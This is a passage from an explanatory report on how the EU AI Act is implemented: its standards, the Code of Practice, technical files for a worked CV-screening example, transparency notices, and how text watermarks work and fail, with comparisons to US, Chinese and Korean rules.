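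The JRC researchers also objected that much of the international work concerns how organisations behave, whereas the Act regulates products. Documents that only make recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because they contain no requirements for a provider to meet. Existing standards also did not cover many modern systems, including those built on generative AI. The researchers did find material worth reusing, such as ISO's information-security standards, some techniques for testing robustness and a planned international taxonomy of transparency, since published as ISO/IEC 12792. They wanted European standards to define how providers choose their measures and thresholds for robustness and accuracy, and what evidence providers need to justify them. They did not expect the standards to set a single pass mark for either property.

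That aim is realistic, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. The seller of the CV tool may eventually have a standard for how to justify a 12% limit, but it would still have to choose the limit.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard that companies are most likely to mention when a customer asks about responsible AI. It describes a management system, which is an organisation's way of setting policies, assigning responsibility, assessing risks, checking its own work and correcting mistakes. A company that sets up such a system for its AI activities can hire an outside auditor to certify it. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies.

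The certificate applies to the management system, not to a product, so an auditor who approves a company's procedure for releasing new models may not have tested any of them.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard under Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall purpose of the two management systems. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. The objection has limits, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will probably be able to reuse many of its procedures, but it cannot treat the certificate as proof that it meets the Act.

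The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is looser still. It organises the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and build the habits that the other three functions depend on.
- **Map:** establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** choose metrics, test the system and track the results.
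- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, act on them and plan for failures.

For the CV tool, the engineers would use "Map" to identify applicants as the people most at risk, and "Measure" would lead them to something like their reformatting test. The framework sets no pass mark, because NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and there is no official certificate. A hospital, a bank or a two-person start-up can therefore use the framework, but a company can also follow it sincerely and accept a level of risk that others would find alarming.

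Some American states have nevertheless given NIST's guidance legal weight. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company can defend itself against liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, offered a similar defence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their published safety frameworks, but it does not name NIST.

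Like the European presumption, this kind of defence rewards companies for following an outside document. But the presumption depends on a text that the Commission has checked against the law's requirements. In Texas, a court would have to decide what it means to "substantially" follow a framework that has no pass mark.

### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, so their providers rely mainly on the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Each chapter contains commitments, each made up of more specific measures.

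Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

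The last of these is about as hard to test as "an appropriate level of robustness". The vague wording has moved from the statute to the Code, and further guidance is now appearing to interpret it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 much as a lawyer would a statute, from its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

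The Code has less legal force than a cited harmonised standard. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The AI Office would therefore have to disprove the compliance of a provider that followed a cited standard. Following the Code would give a provider good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could still find that evidence insufficient.

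Before the amendment, the Commission could have approved the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given it "general validity" across the EU. A complainant to the Ombudsman wanted the Commission to do this, and in February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that included the question, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. Legislators removed the power in July, reasoning that a document with so little legal effect did not need formal approval.

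The Code gave companies usable detail much sooner than the standards did. It was ready in under a year, while the 2023 standards request had produced one cited standard by December 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair to JTC 21, because its texts must work for hiring tools, border checks and medical devices, and be precise enough to shift the burden of proof.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

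Critics object that private committees are making public law. Their case rests partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which concerned building materials, the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it. The court built on that ruling in March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*, often called the Malamud judgment after the organisation's founder. The Commission had refused to give the organisation and an Irish group free copies of toy-safety standards. The court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because citizens must be able to read the law.

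The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reasoning, the public has had a right of access to EN 18286 since October 2026, but not to the eight drafts. The German standards institute offered the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80 during the draft's public enquiry (DIN, 2026). The public therefore gets free access only after the stage when it can most easily influence the text.

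In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee and that outsiders couldn't check who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

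CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating bodies, and their code of conduct forbids experts from revealing without consent who else took part in a discussion. Even the Commission could see only which national institute had appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The Commission also declined to apply the openness ruling to minutes and agendas because it believed disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

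How far industry dominates is much less certain. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission had no official statistics, the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, the group the complaint wanted to expose. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can pay an employee to attend.

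The EU tries to offset this by giving an average of about €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. Some of the groups it funds are influential. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC said in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it had contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental group ECOS mostly just follows the work.

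A deeper objection, which would remain even if seats were fairly distributed, is that some of the committee's choices are moral or political. A standard on bias might require the CV tool to shortlist men and women at similar rates, or to make equally few mistakes about each group. When the groups differ in the data, the tool often cannot do both. An engineer can calculate the consequences of each rule, but that does not settle which is fairer. Elected legislators could have made this choice, but they left it and many others to the committee by using words like "appropriate".

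The Commission's first reply was that standards need technical expertise, most of which is in industry. It rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a strong reason to include industry experts, but it does little to justify hiding their employers' names.

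Defenders of standards also argue that committees can act faster than legislatures. This is plausible for routine updates, such as adding a new type of attack to a test, but less so for the first set of AI standards, whose delays led legislators to postpone the law.

The Commission's own review is the most substantial safeguard. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and its detailed comments in February 2025 suggest that it takes the task seriously. But it told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in technical content once a standard satisfies the law and the procedure. A choice between two measures of fairness could pass as technical content if the standard stated it clearly and made the test reproducible.

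Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, took up the complaint in September 2025. In the opening letter, Anjinho (2025) asked to inspect the Commission's documents and questioned its role. By April 2026 she was satisfied on several points about monitoring and inclusiveness, but not on openness. A further letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

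The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. JTC 21 is still working on most of the texts that will define "appropriate", so any change would have to come quickly to affect the first versions.

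## Technical files kept for regulators

Because most of the standards are unfinished, the seller of the CV-screening tool has to choose its own tests and be ready to justify them. It records its reasons in its technical documentation, a file it keeps for the authorities but does not have to publish. The developer of the language model keeps a separate file on the model.

### Deadlines, storage and small firms

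Article 11, reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, requires a provider to write the file before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. No notified body inspects hiring tools, so the first outsider to read the file may be an official investigating a complaint years after the sale.

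artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the file available for ten years after placing the system on the market. The same period applies to the provider's quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies. Each member state decides how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. A bank that is a provider stores the file with the records it keeps under financial services law.

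Smaller companies may present the same information in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The seller of the CV tool could well qualify, but it would still have to cover every part of the file.

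### The nine parts of a high-risk file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the nine parts. The entries in the right-hand column below are invented. They continue the example of the CV tool, whose robustness test found that trivial edits removed 6 of 50 candidates from the shortlist.

| Part | What the provider must describe | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, links to other software, user interface, instructions | Version 3.2 ranks applicants for office jobs in Spain. Recruiters use it through a website. |
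| 2. Development | Design, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | A rented language model compares each CV with the job description and gives a score from 0 to 100. |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Scores are less reliable for CVs with long career breaks. |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | We count changes to the shortlist because recruiters rarely read further down. |
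| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds, reduces and accepts risks | Main risk: unfair exclusion of older applicants. |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Version 3.2 converts every CV to plain text before scoring. |
| 7. Standards | Cited harmonised standards, or a detailed account of the provider's own solutions | EN 18286 for quality management; our own methods for robustness. |
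| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy attached. |
| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will evaluate performance after sale, including its monitoring plan | Plan attached. |

Part 2 is by far the longest. The seller must explain how it built the tool, including how it used or modified components from other companies. It must state what the tool optimises for, what it assumed about the people the tool will rank, and which trade-offs it accepted to meet the Act's requirements. It must also describe the data it used and its sources, and attach test logs and reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed.

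The dates can matter as much as the results. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Suppose the seller decided in January that trivial edits may displace at most 5 of 50 candidates. Version 3.1 displaced 6 in February and failed, and version 3.2 displaced 3 in March and passed. An official could still think 5 too many. But if the seller had set the limit only after the February test, the official would have reason to suspect it had chosen the number to fit the result.

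In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked out what evidence such a file needs for a recruitment tool that uses another company's language model without further training. The group, made up of academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance.

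They suggest answering it by documenting the prompts the tool sends to the model and running ablation tests, in which engineers remove one feature from the CVs and see how the scores change. The seller could delete graduation years from its 1,000 test applications and run the ranking again. If applicants over 55 rose by an average of 40 places, the tool had probably been using the year as a clue to age. The engineers would record the result and what they did about it. Removing the year permanently might make the tool worse at recognising out-of-date qualifications, a trade-off that belongs in part 2.

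There is little evidence yet on what a good file costs or how well companies will write one, because the duty does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The 488 questions give a rough idea of the work involved, but Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their toolkit with its intended users.

### Files on general-purpose models

The developer of the language model follows a different list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page sets out what its file must contain:

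- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence
- its architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs
- how it works with other software
- the design of the model and its training, with the reasons for the main choices
- the training, testing and validation data: their type, origin, quantity and selection, and any checks for unsuitable sources or bias
- the computing power and time used in training
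- known or estimated energy consumption

The Code of Practice turns this list into a fill-in form. The *Model Documentation Form* specifies how precise each answer should be and who may see it. For the model in the earlier calculation, with 200 billion parameters (assuming that it uses all of them for every token) and 20 trillion training tokens, the entries would look like this:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
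|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training operations | 2.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Origin of the data | Categories, such as web crawling or user data | Same | Same |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |

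The form recommends 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices. Its recommended lengths total only about 3,000 words, so an official examining a particular training decision would usually have to ask for more information.

Under the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories complete the documentation by the time they release the model, update it when the information changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. They send it to the AI Office only on request. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. It can also request documentation on behalf of a national authority that is checking a high-risk system built on the model.

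Customers receive their part of the documentation without asking for it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes the number of parameters in the list of information for customers, but the form gives them only a range. A signatory that follows the form exactly may therefore disclose slightly less than the statute's wording suggests.

### Extra documents for models with systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results to the technical file. They must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and any adaptations such as fine-tuning. Where applicable, they must explain how the software components of the surrounding system fit together. Signatories of the Code also write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report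 on each model. They give both to the AI Office without being asked.

In the Framework, the company defines risk tiers, explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards a model would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Framework names the points in development that trigger additional, quicker evaluations, and explains who is responsible for each risk and how outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to proceed.

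A company must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that a training run will cross 10^25 operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March and finalise the Framework by 12 April. If it wants to release the model on 20 April, the Framework is due by 6 April. The company then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

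The company must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that the company has not been following it. A serious incident involving a similar model from another company could be such a reason. The reassessment must record every departure from the Framework and the reason for it, which would be useful to a regulator. However, the Code gives the AI Office automatic access only to the Framework and its updates, so the office might have to request the reassessment.

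The Model Report contains the company's case for releasing a particular model. It describes the model and its uses, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and documents the evaluations, safeguards and any outside assessments behind that judgement. It must also state the conditions under which the judgement would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the day of release. The company must update it when something seriously weakens the case, such as new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models on the market, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

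### What a certified company would still lack

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how its systems could affect people, and records of internal audits and management reviews. It also has a "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and explains why the company has adopted or left out each one. One control covers technical documentation for users, partners and authorities, but the company decides what each group needs.

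NIST's framework encourages companies to document their systems' purposes, test data, metrics and remaining risks. It does not set a fixed list of documents or a period for keeping them.

If the seller of the CV tool had followed both, it could probably reuse its risk assessments for part 5 of the European file and much of its testing for part 2. It might still lack accuracy figures for particular groups of applicants, signed test reports, and a justification of its metrics. It would also need to write the EU declaration of conformity and a monitoring plan that meets the Act, and keep everything for ten years. The certificate covers only the management system, so it would not show which of these were missing.

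### Gaps inherited from the model

The language-model developer holds much of the information that the seller needs for its file. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they can see the entire computation behind a score, including the parts that other companies' components perform. A seller that rents a closed model has to answer no, but it can attach the developer's published description, record its own prompts and test the outputs. With an open model, it could also analyse which features influenced a score, although access to the weights does not by itself make a large model easy to understand.

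The list of information for customers is nearly a strict subset of the one for authorities. Punzi and colleagues call it a strict subset, but customers also get some practical details that Annex XI does not mention, such as the maximum length of the input. The information customers do not get is more important for a hiring tool because, as the form shows, the developer describes its methods for detecting bias in the training data only to the authorities. An official investigating the CV tool could therefore learn through the AI Office that the developer never checked for age bias, but the seller who had to manage that risk could not.

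The seller can still learn a lot without knowing anything about the training data. For example, it can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent age and compare the scores. It is much harder to explain any difference, or to predict the scores for kinds of CV that the seller has not tested.

Signatories of the Code must also answer requests for further information that customers need to comply with the Act, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Punzi and colleagues give this duty little weight, perhaps too little, though the developer can still withhold trade secrets. The written agreement between seller and supplier could settle such questions in advance. Under the Act, the AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Companies can borrow sample clauses from the Society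 for Computers and Law, or from a set of public purchasing clauses that the Commission supported.

A provider with little information from its supplier may still be able to write something under each of Annex IV's nine headings, because the annex requires information only "as applicable" and covers how the provider used outside components, not how their makers built them. Nobody knows yet whether authorities will accept "the supplier does not disclose this" as an answer.

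### Which system the file describes

The sample file describes version 3.2 of the CV tool, but the seller may revise its prompts every month, and the developer may replace the model behind the same web address. The Act therefore depends on judgements about whether a changed system is still the one the provider assessed, as Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*.

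Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce differences between age groups, and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers also make their own changes. The system's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

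Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps the same function, the same commitments about what counts as working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the same level of performance on those commitments. The hospital system kept its function, but the provider added commitments on fairness and explainability. By this test it became a new system, unless the provider had already set out the planned changes in its documentation.

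This is more informative than accuracy alone, which would have missed the change. But taken literally, the third condition means that even a tiny drop in performance creates a new system. Ferrario combines the commitments into one score, so better performance on one could hide worse performance on another, and someone has to decide how to weight them. Ferrario offers the test as a way to think about audits and has not tried it on providers' files.

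The Act partly addresses this by letting the provider describe, in part 2 of the file, the changes it plans to make and how the system will stay compliant. The seller could state that it will revise its prompts every month, which tests it will repeat, and which limits each revision must meet. It cannot do this for the developer's changes to the model without knowing when they will happen. The developer's form has a field for evidence of which model is running, such as a digital fingerprint of its files, but this also goes only to the authorities. A seller's best protection is probably a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any replacement.

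It is similarly unclear whether one file can cover two versions that exist at the same time, such as when two banks use the CV tool with different settings. Ferrario found that the Act contains no test for this and largely leaves the question to standards and sectoral rules.

The exemption for older systems covers later units of the "same type and model" only while the design stays unchanged. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation does not explain whether a customer's settings count as part of the design. A seller could therefore argue that a heavily customised tool it delivers in 2029 is the same model it first sold in 2027 and needs no file.

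Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's purpose precisely enough to test. "Supports recruitment" would cover almost any later version of the CV tool. "Ranks applicants for office jobs in Spain from CVs in Spanish or English" would let an official see that a version for warehouse jobs in Poland needs a new assessment.

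## Information given to customers, users and the public

By law, the bank that buys the CV tool and the people whose applications it ranks receive documents and notices that are shorter than the tool's technical file, which they will probably never see.

| Audience | What they receive | From whom | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that use a high-risk system | Instructions for use | The system's provider | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
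| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Information on the model's abilities, limits and integration | The model's provider | Since 2 August 2025 |
| People who deal with AI or see its output | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | Providers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026; marks from older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| The public in the EU | A summary of each model's training content | The model's provider | Since 2 August 2025; for older models, from 2 August 2027 |
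| The public in the EU | An entry in a database of high-risk systems | The system's provider | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| The public in the US | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Frontier developers | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |

### Instructions for companies

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy, robustness and security that the deployer can expect, and any known circumstances that could reduce these or create risks. Where appropriate, they must give performance results for particular groups of people. They must also explain how staff should oversee the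 system, what maintenance it needs, how to read its logs and what changes the provider has already planned.

In the sample file on the CV tool, trivial edits displaced 3 of the 50 shortlisted candidates, and scores were less reliable for CVs with long career breaks. Recruiters can do little with a test log, so the instructions might tell them to treat candidates just above and just below the cut-off as equal, and to personally read every CV with a career break of more than two years.

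Because the bank must follow the instructions, the seller's wording also affects who is to blame if something goes wrong. This gives the seller a reason to add many warnings. A manual that required recruiters to check every score by hand would protect the seller but make the tool pointless.

According to the law firm Paul Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the maker of a general chatbot cannot keep it out of the high-risk class with a blanket ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service if the product's documentation, programming examples or advertising make such uses feasible and foreseeable.

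Article 53 requires the developer of the language model to give companies that build on it, such as the seller, the information they need to understand well what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. The minimum list in Annex XII does not include test results, so the seller cannot rely on copying an accuracy figure into its own instructions. It has to run its own tests of the ranking, which it should do anyway, because a model that does well on general tests can still rank CVs badly.

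### Notices and labels for people

Article 50 of the Act covers people who talk to an AI system or see what it produces. The CV tool's ranking runs in the background, so this article does not require anyone to tell applicants about it. The bank will have to tell them under the separate duty that starts in December 2027, and some applicants will also be able to ask for an explanation of the decision.

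The provider of a chatbot on a bank's careers page must design it so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty applies when an AI system is built for a real two-way exchange and communicates directly with a person. The only general exception is when the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. According to Paul Weiss, a notice in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

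Deployers have three duties of their own. If they use a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features, they must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, but they need not say why. They must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

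The bank's press office can publish an AI-written article on mortgage rules without the label if a knowledgeable colleague checks the substance and an editor takes responsibility for the article. A spell-check does not count as review. The deployer must still disclose a deepfake in an artistic or satirical work, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

These labelling duties do not bind private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician for fun and posts it online is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from such work. When the maker is outside the Act, the law may require only the invisible mark that the AI system's provider must add.

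### How machine-readable marks work

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a format that software can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, explains how to do this. It calls for at least two layers of marking on most content, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements.

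One layer is a signed note in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file. The AI system records that it made or altered the image and signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Software can then check that nobody has changed the note. Many companies, including camera makers, use an open standard called C2PA for this.

The other layer is a watermark hidden in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The marking code exempts text of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

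Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. Normally a random number settles the choice. A simplified version of the watermark, with the two words equally likely, works as follows:

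1. The program draws two candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities. Both draws may give the same word.
2. It uses a secret key and the preceding few words to give each candidate word a 0 or a 1. Without the key, these numbers look like coin tosses.
3. It writes the candidate with the higher number and breaks ties at random.

Half the time, both draws give the same word, which has a 1 with probability ½. The other half, the draws differ, and the winner has a 1 unless both words received a 0, which makes the probability ¾. Overall, the probability that the chosen word has a 1 is:

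½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625

A detector with the key recalculates the numbers and counts the 1s. After 100 choices like this, the expected count is about 50 in unmarked text and 62 or 63 in marked text. Chance typically shifts the count by about 5, so a cut-off halfway between would misclassify about one text in ten. After 400 choices, the expected counts are 200 and 250, chance shifts the count by only about 10, and fewer than one text in a hundred is misclassified. The full method runs many such rounds for each word, so it gets more evidence from the same text.

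Critics of Anthropic's announcement argued that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the marking code, that quality suffers only in very short texts. To test this, Google DeepMind had given some users of its Gemini chatbot a watermarked model, and it found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. Both have a stake in the answer, but the method's design supports their claims. The numbers used to choose between words depend on the preceding words, so the program may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. It picks only from the model's own candidate words.

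### Where marks fail

A text watermark works only where more than one next word is suitable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so watermarking cannot change the word, and the word provides no evidence of a watermark. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weak marks, and the Commission excludes source code from the marking duty. Paraphrasing removes the watermark by replacing the words. Metadata is even easier to lose, since a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it.

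A detected watermark can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own press releases could leave an AI signature in them. Anthropic says light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. But a translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. If an applicant wrote a CV in Polish and had Claude translate it into Spanish, the CV could test positive, and a recruiter would be wrong to take this as proof that AI had invented the contents. The United Nations University's comment, *Provenance, Not Proof*, draws the same distinction in its title.

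The absence of a watermark proves even less, because the text may come from an older model, a company that does not comply, or an open-weight model on someone's own computer. Software adds the watermark as it picks each word, and anyone running an open-weight model controls that software and can switch the watermark off.

Ordinary readers mostly cannot check for themselves whether AI wrote a text. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers everyone a free tool for checking files, but limits text detection to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. The marking code permits this limit because text watermarks are less reliable. There is also a security argument for it, since someone trying to evade detection could use a detector to keep editing until the signal disappeared. But the limit means that someone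 who suspects that AI wrote a product review has to ask an organisation with access to check it.

Even those organisations may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). They can, for example, use a shared detector or put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

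### The first months of marking

Companies had made little progress on marking AI-generated text voluntarily before the law applied. In 2024, OpenAI dropped its plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after a company survey found that almost 30% of users would use the product less, as Search Engine Journal reported. If only one company marks its text, it may lose customers to rivals, which is a good argument for a common rule.

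The European Commission approved its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines did not yet apply, because formal adoption had to wait for translations into the EU's other languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, but the other duties in Article 50 had no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount is the maximum (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

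By early December, Anthropic listed watermark support for 19 Claude models, many of them released before the August deadline. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how varied the model's word choices are. Companies that build products on these models often change these settings, and they have their own duty to make sure the output is marked.

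Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor the image-generation company Midjourney appears on the list.

Under China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, AI services must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files and tell users that the content is AI-generated, or that it may be if the only evidence is the uploader's statement or other signs of AI use. The AI Act places no such duty on platforms, so a mark in an image file may stay invisible to people who see the image on social media.

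South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated output. People must be able to clearly notice the label on realistic synthetic images, audio and video. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What the public can look up

Article 53 requires a public summary of training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the types of data, their approximate amounts and their main sources: public datasets, licensed data, websites, users' data and synthetic data. It also covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

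The developer must list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content it collected from them. A small company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that collected text from 5 million domains would therefore name 500,000. A national newspaper would probably be on the list, but the owner of a small photography site might not, and neither could tell which pages or pictures the developer used. The summary can help copyright owners decide whether to ask questions, but it will rarely be enough to prove a case.

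The EU database will hold entries on most high-risk systems whose uses are listed in Annex III. Each entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, and the declaration of conformity. For most uses it also includes the instructions for use, so someone applying for a job at a bank could read about the known weaknesses of a CV-screening tool. But among users of high-risk systems, only public authorities have to register, so the applicant could not learn from the database that the bank uses the tool. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. The database will also list systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

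California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish the safety framework it follows. The framework covers how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

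The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic facts such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, which many laboratories already publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains this information. New York's amended RAISE Act will require similar publications.

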